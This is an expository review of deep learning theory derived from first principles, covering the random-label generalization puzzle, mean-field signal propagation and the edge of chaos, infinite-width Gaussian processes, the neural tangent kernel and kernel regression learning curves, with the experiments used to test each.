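# Statistical Theories of Deep Neural Networks: What Has Been Derived From First Principles and How It Has Been Tested

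## What has to be explained, and what a derivation from first principles would be

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, arranged in layers. A computer adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match a set of examples, such as photographs labeled with the names of the things in them. The function can then be used on new cases. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use such networks. Each operation in a network is simple and can be inspected, but training methods came mostly from trial and error, and nobody can yet fully explain why trained networks work so well on new cases. Statistical theories of deep learning treat the parameters as random quantities and calculate what a typical network will do, much as physicists calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

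### A network as a formula

The building block is the neuron. It takes in numbers s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and so forms the sum

z = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

A fixed curve, the activation function, then turns z into the neuron's output. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In the basic version, the multilayer perceptron, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The number of neurons in a hidden layer is the width n, and the number of layers a signal passes through is the depth L.

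A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has nine constants, six of them weights and three biases. Set the biases to zero and let the activation function be the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. One such network is

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  
h₂ = ReLU(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂)  
output = h₁ − 0.5h₂

For the input (3, 1) both hidden neurons give 2, and the output is 2 − 1 = 1.

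Suppose the right answer was 2. The loss measures the error and can be half the squared difference, which here is 0.5. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each constant would change the loss, then moves every constant a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For the weight from h₁ to the output, the derivative is (1 − 2) × 2 = −2, so with a step size (the learning rate) of 0.01 that weight rises from 1 to 1.02. After all nine constants have moved, the output is 1.23 and the loss is 0.30. Real training repeats this step many thousands of times, usually on a small random batch of examples each time, which is why it is called stochastic gradient descent. The training loss is the average loss over the P training examples, and the test loss is the average over fresh examples. A network generalizes when it also does well on the fresh examples.

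Before training, programmers draw the initial weights at random, and they must choose the variance of that draw. If the weights all started equal, every neuron in a layer would compute the same thing and receive the same correction at every step. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), a book-length attempt at a theory, gives the example of a network with four inputs, three hidden layers of five neurons each and one output, which has 91 constants. The number of constants grows in proportion to depth and with the square of width, and the largest networks of 2021 already had more than 100 billion.

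### The puzzle of the random labels

Classical statistical learning theory relates generalization to capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a class of functions can fit any data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the theory's central theorem. Capacity is finite if and only if, given enough examples, the training error and the error on fresh data are guaranteed, with high probability, to differ by at most some small ε for every function in the class at once. For a given number of examples, ε grows with capacity, and a network's capacity grows with its number of weights. For modern networks, ε is so large that the guarantee puts no useful limit on the error on fresh data.

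Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether the networks are as flexible as their size suggests. Their test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 images for training. They replaced every training label with a random one, so that a photograph of an aeroplane might be labelled a frog, and trained the same networks with the same settings as before. The networks fitted the random labels even though the labels had no relation to the images.

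| Network | Weights (millions) | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers of 512 | 1.74 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer of 512 | 1.21 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

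Guessing would score 10%. On ImageNet, with over a million images in a thousand classes, a larger network trained on random labels reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy. Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor, and the networks could also fit images of pure noise. For all the runs in the table, Zhang and colleagues had switched off explicit regularization, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which is supposed to prevent this kind of memorizing. Switching it on raised the Inception network's test accuracy on true labels from about 86% to about 89%, so it helps but explains little of the network's accuracy.

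A bound that depends only on what the network could fit has the same value for true and random labels, because only the labels differ. On random labels, the Inception network's training and test accuracy are 90 points apart, so a valid bound must be at least 90 points. On the true labels the gap is only 14 points, which a bound of 90 doesn't explain. Counting only the functions that gradient descent reaches, rather than all those the architecture could express, doesn't help. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a network confined to a small class of functions would have failed to fit the random labels, and its training error would have shown this. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is defined as the average success of a class at matching random labels, so for these networks it must be close to 1, its largest value.

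Counting the weights makes this less surprising. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2P + d weights can reproduce any labels on P examples of d numbers each. Their proof projects the examples onto a line on which no two coincide and puts the kink of one neuron just before each example. Each neuron adds one free weight, so the labels can be set one at a time, in order along the line. For CIFAR-10 as they cropped it, the formula gives about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as the Inception network has.

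The experiment does not refute any theorem. The classical guarantee covers all possible data distributions, and a network can do well on photographs without such a guarantee. The argument also does not apply to bounds that take the data into account, for instance through the margin by which a network separates the classes. More data does not fix the other bounds, though. If a fraction q of all labels is unavoidably wrong, a network that fits its training set perfectly has a gap of at least q between its training and test error, however large the training set is. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues described double descent, in which test error first falls and then rises as a model grows towards the size at which it can just fit the training data, and falls again beyond that size. An explanation of these results has to involve the data and the training procedure as well as the architecture.

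### Why large numbers help

The large size of neural networks makes the classical bounds useless, but it also makes another kind of calculation possible. If a neuron has n inputs, each of size about 1, and its weights are drawn independently with mean zero and variance 1/n, then the weighted sum z of its inputs has variance of about 1 whatever n is. Because z is a sum of many small, independent terms, the central limit theorem implies that its distribution approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as n grows. A Gaussian is completely determined by its mean and variance, and a joint Gaussian distribution of several quantities is determined by their means, variances and covariances, which measure how each pair varies together.

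The value of z at any one neuron stays random, but its average over a wide layer is nearly fixed. The mean of z² over n neurons typically differs from 1 by about √(2/n), which is 14% for a hundred neurons and 1.4% for ten thousand. Averages like this set the variance in the next layer, so the calculation can proceed layer by layer with a few numbers in place of millions of weights. Training complicates the calculation because it makes the weights depend on one another and on the data. Whether hidden layers still adapt to the data as n goes to infinity depends on how the initial weights and learning rates scale with n.

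Kernels recur throughout the field. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and so determines how much fitting one changes the prediction for the other. In the nine-constant network above, the training step on the input (3, 1) raised the output there by 0.23 and the output at (1, 3), which was not among the examples, by 0.07. If we know these influences for all pairs of inputs and they stay fixed, training reduces to solving a system of linear equations. The prediction for a new input is then a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, with weights chosen to fit the training answers exactly. Zhang and colleagues solved such a system for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, without preprocessing the images. The fit was exact, the test error was 1.2%, and regularization did not lower the test error. The puzzle of why a model that fits its training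 data perfectly can still generalize therefore also arises for kernel methods, where the mathematics is much easier than for deep networks.

This fit has the smallest norm (a measure of the function's overall size) of all the exact fits that the kernel allows, and stochastic gradient descent often finds it unaided. In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin conjecture that something similar happens in general. They suggest that many spare weights make an exact fit easy to find, that gradient methods favour certain fits over others, and that the part of the function that fits the noise does little harm to predictions. A preference for simple functions may not be enough to explain why the predictions are good. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the digits with a standard image filter, the norm rose from about 220 to 390, yet the test error halved. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue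 more broadly that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function, by any of the proposed measures, with generalization. This is a good reason to calculate the test error itself.

The Bayesian posterior over weights is a way to attempt this without following gradient descent step by step. Imagine drawing the weights at random an enormous number of times, and keeping each network with a probability that falls as its training loss rises. The survivors are a sample from the posterior,

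p(weights | data) ∝ p(weights) × exp(−loss / T)

where T sets how much error the selection tolerates. The average of their outputs is the Bayesian prediction. Nobody trains a large network like this. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that the noise in stochastic gradient descent varies with direction, weights and data, so that training need not settle into a distribution of this form at all. Results about the posterior therefore need a separate check against networks trained in the ordinary way.

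The formula, like much of the field, comes from physics, with the loss in place of an energy and T in place of a temperature. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network of N two-state neurons whose energy falls as they update, so that a damaged pattern moves to the nearest energy minimum, where a memory is stored. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) compares the equations with those for magnetic materials. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky solved the model in 1985 with methods developed for disordered magnets called spin glasses, and found that recall breaks down beyond about 0.14N patterns (Europhysics News, 2025). Elizabeth Gardner then reversed the problem, taking the patterns as given and calculating what fraction of all possible weight settings would store them. *The space of interactions in neural networks*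 (Mézard, 1989) rederived her results by another route, including the limit of 2N random patterns for the best possible network with continuous weights. In her approach the weights fluctuate as if at a temperature, and their distribution is effectively the posterior. The method also gave learning curves for typical data, which showed much richer behaviour than worst-case bounds predict, according to the review *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019). Meanwhile Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and others had added a temperature and hidden neurons to Hopfield's network and called the result the Boltzmann machine. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

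### What counts as a derivation, and as a test

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is already emerging. It defines a deep learning system by four ingredients: the architecture, the data, the task (in effect the loss) and the learning rule, which includes the random initialization. An experimenter can inspect all four and record every weight at every step. A derivation from first principles starts from these ingredients and ends in a measurable number or curve. It may use measured properties of the data, since the data are one of the ingredients, but not a constant adjusted to make the curve match the trained network. Roberts and Yaida compare the situation with the steam engine. Thermodynamics summarized careful observations of it, and statistical mechanics later derived the same laws from the motion of molecules.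 Like thermodynamics, a power law fitted to measured losses summarizes observations without deriving them.

Roberts and Yaida also show where the work lies. Write θ for all the constants at the start and θ* for their values after training. The trained function is then a series around the starting point, schematically

f(θ*) = f(θ) + (θ* − θ) f′(θ) + ½(θ* − θ)² f″(θ) + …

The series has infinitely many terms, each of them random because θ is random, and θ* depends jointly on the draw of θ, the learning algorithm and the examples. To get an answer, a theorist has to idealize something. One can let the width go to infinity, drop the activation function, replace gradient descent with the posterior, or assume that the data have a simple form. The result is a prediction about typical behaviour, not a worst-case guarantee, and it can be wrong for a real network if the idealization removed something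 that mattered.

How much a successful test proves depends largely on what was tested. The easiest test is to draw networks at random, leave them untrained and measure how signals pass through them. Thousands of draws take little computation, and the measurements can agree very closely with theory, but such agreement is evidence only about the starting point, not about learning. Even these checks are not always published. Roberts and Yaida verified their formulas numerically but left the plots out of their book.

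Small trained networks are a harder test because the prediction must still hold after training. Researchers often use a teacher-student setting, in which a student network learns from data produced by a known teacher network, so they know the right answer exactly. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a student with 200 hidden neurons learned from a teacher with three. With a small multiplier on the student's output, its weights grew and lined up with the teacher's. With a large multiplier, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. The inputs had only two dimensions, far fewer than photographs or text have.

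Few predictions have been tested on networks of practical size trained on real data, the test that matters most to users. Those that have usually concern a single quantity, such as the best learning rate as a language model grows wider. Even when such a prediction succeeds, its derivation can remain in doubt. Simon and colleagues report that one such rule, derived for infinite width, holds well in transformers, the architecture behind language models, but that the infinite-width theory does not fully explain why it works so well at the widths people use.

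## Random networks of infinite width: how deep a signal can travel

The variance of the initial weights matters little in a shallow network but a lot in a deep one, because each layer slightly enlarges or shrinks the signal and these changes compound. A signal that loses a tenth of its size in every layer is about 38,000 times smaller after 100 layers. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) worked out how signals change from layer to layer in a very wide network with random weights. They used mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the many separate influences on one element with their average.

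### From one layer to the next

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the weighted sums that the n neurons of one layer compute, and let φ be the activation function. Neuron i in the next layer computes

z′ᵢ = bᵢ + wᵢ₁φ(z₁) + wᵢ₂φ(z₂) + … + wᵢₙφ(zₙ)

Draw every weight independently with mean zero and variance σ_w²/n, and every bias with mean zero and variance σ_b². If we hold the lower layer fixed, the central limit theorem makes z′ᵢ approximately Gaussian. (If the weights and biases are themselves Gaussian, z′ᵢ is exactly Gaussian at any width, given the layer below.) Its mean is zero and its variance is

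σ_b² + σ_w² × (average of φ(zⱼ)² over the n neurons)

As n grows, this average settles on its expected value. The zⱼ are Gaussian too, by the same argument applied one layer down. If q is their variance, each of them behaves like √q ζ, where ζ is a standard Gaussian number with mean zero and variance one. The variance in the next layer is therefore

q′ = σ_w² E[φ(√q ζ)²] + σ_b²

where E stands for the average over ζ. The quantity q measures the size of the signal, and this map gives its size in every layer, starting from the input. Nothing about the individual weights is left in it.

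Tanh is an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. With σ_w² = 1.76 and σ_b² = 0.05, the map brings q to a fixed value, q* = 0.57, whatever the size of the input. At that value the average of tanh² is 0.295, and 1.76 × 0.295 + 0.05 = 0.57, so q stays the same from one layer to the next. Poole and colleagues compared the map with simulated tanh networks of 1,000 neurons per layer. Individual networks followed the predicted curve closely, and the signal often came within 1% of its final size in four layers.

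### Order, chaos and the line between them

After a few layers, then, the size of the signal holds almost no information about the input. The differences between inputs can last much longer. Send two similar inputs through the same network, and suppose that their weighted sums at neuron j are zⱼ and zⱼ + δⱼ, with δⱼ small. The activation function turns this difference into about φ′(zⱼ)δⱼ, where φ′ is its slope. In the next layer the biases cancel, since they are the same for both inputs, and the difference at each neuron is a random sum with variance

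σ_w² × (average of φ′(zⱼ)²δⱼ² over the n neurons)

Once both signals have settled at size q*, the δⱼ in a wide layer are nearly independent of the zⱼ, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. The mean squared difference therefore grows in each layer by the factor

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* ζ)²]

If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase. The random biases, which are the same for every input, outweigh the inputs, so differences between inputs shrink toward zero with depth. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase. The random weights make similar inputs less alike until, with a bounded function such as tanh, their correlation settles at a value below 1. The critical line, or edge of chaos, is the set of weight and bias variances for which χ = 1. The tanh example above lies on it, because the average squared slope at q* = 0.57 is 0.568, and 1.76 × 0.568 is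 1.00.

Poole and colleagues also sent a circle of inputs through random networks. In the ordered phase the circle contracted towards a point, and in the chaotic phase it became a tangle whose total curvature grew exponentially with depth. Correlations between inputs typically took about 20 layers to settle, five times as many as the signal size took.

The slope of the ReLU is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. A Gaussian number with mean zero is positive half the time, so the average squared slope is 1/2 and χ = σ_w²/2. Criticality therefore requires σ_w² = 2, which means a variance of 2/n for each weight. Kaiming He and colleagues had proposed this variance in 2015, and it is now a standard choice known as He initialization. The size map becomes q′ = σ_w²q/2 + σ_b², so the signal also keeps its size if σ_w² = 2 and the biases start at zero. The critical line of the ReLU is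 thus a single point, as Caesar (2026) notes in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*. The same study finds that the critical line for tanh moves to slightly larger weight variances when the width is finite.

The factor χ applies only to small differences between inputs. Large ones shrink even at criticality. If two inputs to a critical ReLU network are at right angles, their correlation is 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) describes how deep ReLU networks therefore gradually lose the information that distinguishes inputs. With a smooth activation function such as tanh, the remaining difference (one minus the correlation) eventually falls in proportion to 1/depth at criticality, which is far slower than the exponential decay away from the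 critical line.

### The depth scale and its test

In the ordered phase, a small squared difference shrinks by the factor χˡ over l layers. This can be written as e^(−l/ξ), with

ξ = −1/ln χ

The depth scale ξ = −1/ln χ is the number of layers over which the squared difference falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its value. It is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9, about 99.5 for χ = 0.99, and infinite at χ = 1. In the chaotic phase this formula would give a negative number, so ξ instead measures how quickly two inputs approach their final correlation. Its formula then replaces the average squared slope with the average product of the slopes at two inputs with that correlation.

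Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, derived these depth scales and showed that the squared gradient is also multiplied by χ at each layer on its way back from the output, so it vanishes in the ordered phase and explodes in the chaotic one. With χ = 0.9, it would fall to about 10⁻¹¹ of its original value over 240 layers. The derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. Even so, in random networks of 240 layers and 300 neurons per layer, with MNIST digits as inputs, gradients grew or shrank exponentially at close to the predicted rates.

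The results above concern untrained networks, but Schoenholz and colleagues also tested whether ξ predicts which networks can be trained. They trained plain networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with weight variances from 1 to 4 and a bias variance of 0.05. Training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, which is 57 layers when χ = 0.9. This limit did not obviously depend on the dataset, the length of training or which of two optimizers they used. *Towards quantifying information flows* (2021) reports repeating the experiment and finding the same pattern, with the deepest trainable networks near a weight variance of 1.76.

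This is impressive for a theory that uses no information about the data, but Schoenholz and colleagues read the number six off their plots rather than deriving it, and they left open why it holds. At a depth of 6ξ, the squared difference between two inputs has shrunk by a factor of about 400, and the theory does not explain why training should fail there rather than at 4ξ or 10ξ.

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, allowed a more discriminating test. With dropout, even two identical inputs give different signals, so exact criticality is impossible and ξ stays finite. The right weight variance can still keep the gradients stable, so gradients alone would not limit the trainable depth. Yet switching off just 1% of the neurons limited it to about 100 layers, and ξ predicted the boundary well. The loss of similarity information, which ξ measures, therefore limited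 training.

### Ten thousand layers

In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) extended the theory to convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. The number of channels, or separate filtered images in a layer, plays the role of width. The critical line is the same as for the multilayer perceptron, and the trainable depth on MNIST again followed 6ξ, in networks of up to 600 layers.

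Criticality alone was not enough to train much deeper networks well. The factor χ is an average over directions, so some differences can still grow while others vanish. Xiao and colleagues therefore initialized the networks with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. A 4,000-layer network with critical Gaussian weights was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST after 90,000 training steps. With orthogonal weights, the network reached 95% after 10,000 steps.

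Networks of 32 to 8,192 layers could fit their CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but deeper networks did worse on new images, and the deepest was barely better than a multilayer perceptron. The theory suggests this happened because random filters blend neighbouring positions, so only spatially uniform patterns survive after many layers. Xiao and colleagues fixed the problem by giving only the central weights of each filter nonzero starting values.

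With this initialization they trained a plain tanh network of 10,000 layers and 128 channels, without residual connections or normalization. It reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. To save computation they had shrunk the images to 7 × 7 or 8 × 8 positions in the first few layers, which limited the accuracy. A 50-layer network without this shrinking reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10, about as good as the best tanh network they could find in the literature. Adding depth beyond tens or hundreds of layers did not improve test performance.

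Engineers had already found another way to train deep networks, using residual connections and batch normalization, which both date from 2015. By 2018 some of the best image classifiers used them to train hundreds of layers. The mean-field calculation helps to explain why they work. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. If the layer's own contribution is random with mean zero, the squared difference between two inputs grows by a factor of 1 + χ, which is never below 1, so differences no longer die out exponentially. They can grow exponentially instead. With χ = 1, the squared difference doubles in every layer. Normalization layers counter this growth by rescaling the signal to a fixed size, across a batch of examples (batch normalization) or across the neurons of a layer (layer normalization).

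Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that residual connections and normalization play the same separate roles in very wide networks. Residual connections made gradients explode with depth, and layer normalization could help contain them. According to earlier work they cite, batch normalization helps remove the ordered phase. With both residual connections and normalization, the exact variance of the initial weights matters much less than it does in a plain network. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues suspected that the two also improve the models, because their own plain networks could be trained at any depth but still stopped improving.

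### A random network as a distribution over functions

The map for signal size has a companion for pairs of inputs. Let K(x, x′) be the average product of a neuron's weighted sums for inputs x and x′. Then

K′(x, x′) = σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²

where u and v are Gaussian numbers whose variances and covariance are the values of K in the layer below. For x = x′ this is the signal-size map again. At infinite width, the outputs for any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariances K. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process, and K is its kernel. Drawing random weights for an infinitely wide network is therefore the same as drawing a function from a known distribution.

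Radford Neal showed in 1994 that a random network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process as the layer becomes infinitely wide. Lee, Bahri and colleagues derived the same result for any depth in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives a rigorous proof for certain sequences of networks with more than one hidden layer.

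The result turns Bayesian learning into linear algebra. The outputs on the training examples and on a new input x* are jointly Gaussian, so fixing the training answers y leaves a Gaussian distribution for the new output. Its mean is

f(x*) = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

Here K is the P × P matrix of kernel values between training examples, k* lists the kernel values between x* and each of them, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the assumed noise in the answers. This is kernel regression. Suppose a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and critical weights has a single training example, with the answer 1 and no noise. For a new input of the same size at right angles to the example, the prediction is 0.32, the correlation computed earlier, and 90% of the original variance remains.

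Lee and colleagues compared these predictions with multilayer perceptrons trained by gradient descent. They tuned both kinds of model and treated class labels as numbers to fit.

| Training examples | Trained network, ReLU | Gaussian process, ReLU | Trained network, tanh | Gaussian process, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 92.5% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| MNIST, 10,000 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
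| MNIST, 50,000 | 98.6% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 32.3% | 36.1% | 33.8% | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 45.5% | 47.8% | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 53.1% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The Gaussian process was more accurate than the trained networks in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the networks came closer to it as they got wider. It was most accurate near the critical line, and its accuracy fell faster on either side as depth increased. The calculation that predicts which networks gradient descent can train therefore also predicts which kernels will be accurate.

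These networks were multilayer perceptrons, which are poor at recognizing photographs. Training can still add something in convolutional networks. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018) reports that carefully tuned gradient descent can clearly beat the corresponding Gaussian process. Part of the reason may be that the infinite limit loses the benefit of applying the same filter everywhere in the image. Without pooling layers (which average over positions), a convolutional network's Gaussian process is identical to that of a network with separate filters at every position.

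A more general limitation is that K depends on the architecture, the inputs and the initial variances, but not on the answers in the training data. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lecture notes* that the network's internal representations therefore cannot adapt to the task. They also stress that the result assumes a fixed number of training examples while the width goes to infinity. In practice, networks are often trained on far more examples than they have neurons in a layer.

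### Trainable networks that do not generalize

The mean-field account describes networks before training, and the derivation of χ no longer applies once gradient descent has changed the weights. The evidence that good networks are critical is also limited. According to *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025), most of it still comes from growth rates like χ rather than from the statistics of activity in the network.

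A network that can be trained may still do poorly on new examples. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz trained convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a 20 × 20 grid of depths and weight variances. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached 100% training accuracy but only about 10% test accuracy, no better than guessing. Their analysis of very wide networks explains this. In the chaotic phase, a training step's effect on the network's output for the example used in that step grows with depth L as χᴸ, while its effect on the outputs for other inputs stays bounded. With χ = 1.1 and 100 layers, χᴸ is about 14,000. The network can therefore memorize the training images without learning anything that applies to new ones.

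This seems to contradict the finding that chaotic networks deeper than about 6ξ don't train. The learning rate probably explains the difference. In the chaotic phase, the largest usable learning rate falls exponentially with depth. Schoenholz and colleagues used a few fixed rates, whereas the later experiment used a rate calculated from the theory for each network. The depth limit in the chaotic phase may therefore have been partly a result of those fixed rates.

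In the ordered phase, by contrast, training time grows exponentially with depth, but a network that does train can generalize. On the critical line, training remains possible at any depth, and the part of the prediction that depends on the data fades only as 1/L with depth L. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz take this slow decay as the reason critically initialized networks with thousands of layers could still classify new images.

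## Training at infinite width: the neural tangent kernel

The Gaussian process describes what a very wide network would predict after Bayesian learning. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that gradient descent on a very wide network also amounts to kernel regression, with a different kernel built from the network's gradients. Training then becomes a linear problem, and the test error has a formula.

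### From gradient descent to a kernel

Let f(x) be the network's output, θ₁, θ₂, … its weights and biases, and x_μ and y_μ the μ-th training input and its answer. Take half the mean squared error over the P examples as the loss. With very small steps, gradient descent moves each weight at the rate

dθₖ/dt = −(1/P) Σ_μ (f(x_μ) − y_μ) ∂f(x_μ)/∂θₖ

The output at any input x changes because the weights change. Its rate of change is the sum over k of ∂f(x)/∂θₖ times dθₖ/dt, which gives

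df(x)/dt = −(1/P) Σ_μ Θ(x, x_μ) (f(x_μ) − y_μ)

Θ(x, x′) = Σₖ ∂f(x)/∂θₖ × ∂f(x′)/∂θₖ

The neural tangent kernel Θ is large for two inputs when changing the same weights moves both outputs in the same direction. For the nine-constant network in the first section, Θ is 22.75 between the input (3, 1) and itself, and 6.75 between (3, 1) and (1, 3). The output for (3, 1) was too low by 1 and the learning rate was 0.01, so the predicted rises in the two outputs after one training step are 0.2275 and 0.0675. The actual rises were 0.2286 and 0.0668.

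Apart from the small steps, these equations involve no approximation. The trouble is that Θ depends on the weights, which move. In the small network, a single step raised Θ at (3, 1) from 22.75 to 23.21. To get a solvable problem, expand the network to first order around its initial weights θ⁰:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ⁰) + Σₖ (θₖ − θₖ⁰) ∂f(x; θ⁰)/∂θₖ

This linearized network can still be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights. Its gradients, and therefore Θ, never change. The P training errors then obey a linear equation whose matrix is Θ/P, evaluated between all pairs of training examples. The eigenvectors of that matrix split the errors into components that do not influence one another, and each component shrinks at its own rate:

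component i at time t = component i at the start × e^(−λᵢt)

where λᵢ is the eigenvalue. Jacot and colleagues estimated the three largest eigenvalues for 512 MNIST digits as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. At a learning rate of 1, the first component falls to 37% of its initial size in about 22 steps, the second in about 930 and the third in about 1,280. The first is nearly constant across the digits, so the network gets the average answer right long before it tells the digits apart. Components with small eigenvalues often contain mostly noise, which is a reason to stop training early.

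When all the errors have reached zero, the prediction averaged over initial draws is given by the kernel regression formula of the previous section, with Θ in place of K and no noise term. A single network's prediction also includes a random term left over from its initial function. This term is zero at the training examples.

### Why the kernel stays fixed

Linearization is only useful if the weights stay close to where they started. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

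f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)

in which every aⱼ and every entry of wⱼ starts with a typical size of 1. Moving the factor 1/√n out of the weights leaves the random functions unchanged, but it affects how fast the weights learn. The derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is about 1/√n. Θ adds up products of two such derivatives, each about 1/n, so it is effectively an average over the n neurons and varies little between random draws.

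During training, each weight moves in proportion to its derivative, by about 1/√n. This changes the output by about 1/n. Gradient descent gives these changes the same sign, so n of them add up to order 1, enough to fit the data. Each hidden neuron's response changes by only about 1/√n, or 1% for ten thousand neurons. The resulting changes in the kernel Θ have different signs at different neurons and mostly cancel. At fixed depth, the total change in Θ falls as 1/n, according to proofs and experiments cited in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2020).

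Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel becomes both non-random and constant for any fixed depth, letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another while the training set stays fixed. The limiting kernel follows from a recursion much like the one for K:

Θ′(x, x′) = K′(x, x′) + σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] Θ(x, x′)

Θ′ and K′ are the kernels one layer up, and φ′ is again the slope of the activation function. The first term comes from training the top layer and the second from training the layers below it. When x = x′, the factor multiplying Θ is χ, so χ governs both how signals spread in a random network and how strongly its lower layers learn. The proof assumes that the activation function has a bounded second derivative, which rules out the ReLU, but Jacot and colleagues thought this assumption was unnecessary and used ReLUs in their experiments.

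In one experiment, they trained networks of depth 4 on a simple function of points on a circle. After 200 steps, the kernel had visibly grown at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. In another, they chose a target that differed from the initial function by a single eigenvector of the MNIST kernel. An infinitely wide network would approach this target in a straight line, and real networks came closer to doing so as their width rose from 100 to 10,000. Narrower networks converged faster, probably because a growing kernel has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

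### The expected test error

The decay rates describe errors on the training examples. To predict errors on new inputs, we need the kernel's eigenfunctions over the whole distribution of inputs. These are functions ψᵢ for which averaging Θ(x, x′)ψᵢ(x′) over x′ returns λᵢψᵢ(x). Write the true function as a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients vᵢ, and suppose that the answers contain noise of variance ε². If the kernel fits P examples exactly, the expected test error depends on a single number κ, the solution of

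Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = P

On average, regression recovers a fraction ℓᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of component i. Components with eigenvalues well above κ are learned almost completely, and those well below it hardly at all. More data lowers κ. The mean squared error on new, equally noisy answers is approximately

test error = P/(P − Σᵢℓᵢ²) × (Σᵢ(1 − ℓᵢ)²vᵢ² + ε²)

The bracket contains the unlearned part of the target plus the noise. The factor in front is always above 1 and measures how much the error grows because the model fits noise and unlearned components as if they were learnable.

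Peter Sollich derived an early version of the formula in 2001. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, obtained it with the replica method, a technique from spin-glass theory. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, gave a shorter derivation. The learned coefficients depend linearly on the true ones, through a matrix that varies with the training set. If we replace the eigenfunctions with independent Gaussian variables, the average of this matrix is diagonal, so each component of the target contributes on average only to its own coefficient. Removing one component at a time then shows that every diagonal entry has the form λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), with the same κ for every component.

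An exact theorem determines κ. It states that, for any kernel that fits its training data without regularization, the learned fractions of a complete set of orthogonal functions sum to P. Each new example therefore adds one to the total, and the kernel only determines how that total is divided among the functions. Raising one eigenvalue increases the learned fraction of its own component and reduces those of the others, so no kernel can learn every function well.

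The simplest case has M components with equal eigenvalues, a target of total size 1 and no noise. The fractions are equal and sum to P, so each is P/M. The bracket is (1 − P/M)² and the factor in front is 1/(1 − P/M), so the test error is 1 − P/M. With 800 components, 400 examples leave half the error and 800 leave none. Canatar and colleagues confirmed this linear decline in simulations of that size. A kernel with equal eigenvalues therefore needs as many examples as components, and faster learning requires unequal eigenvalues that suit the task.

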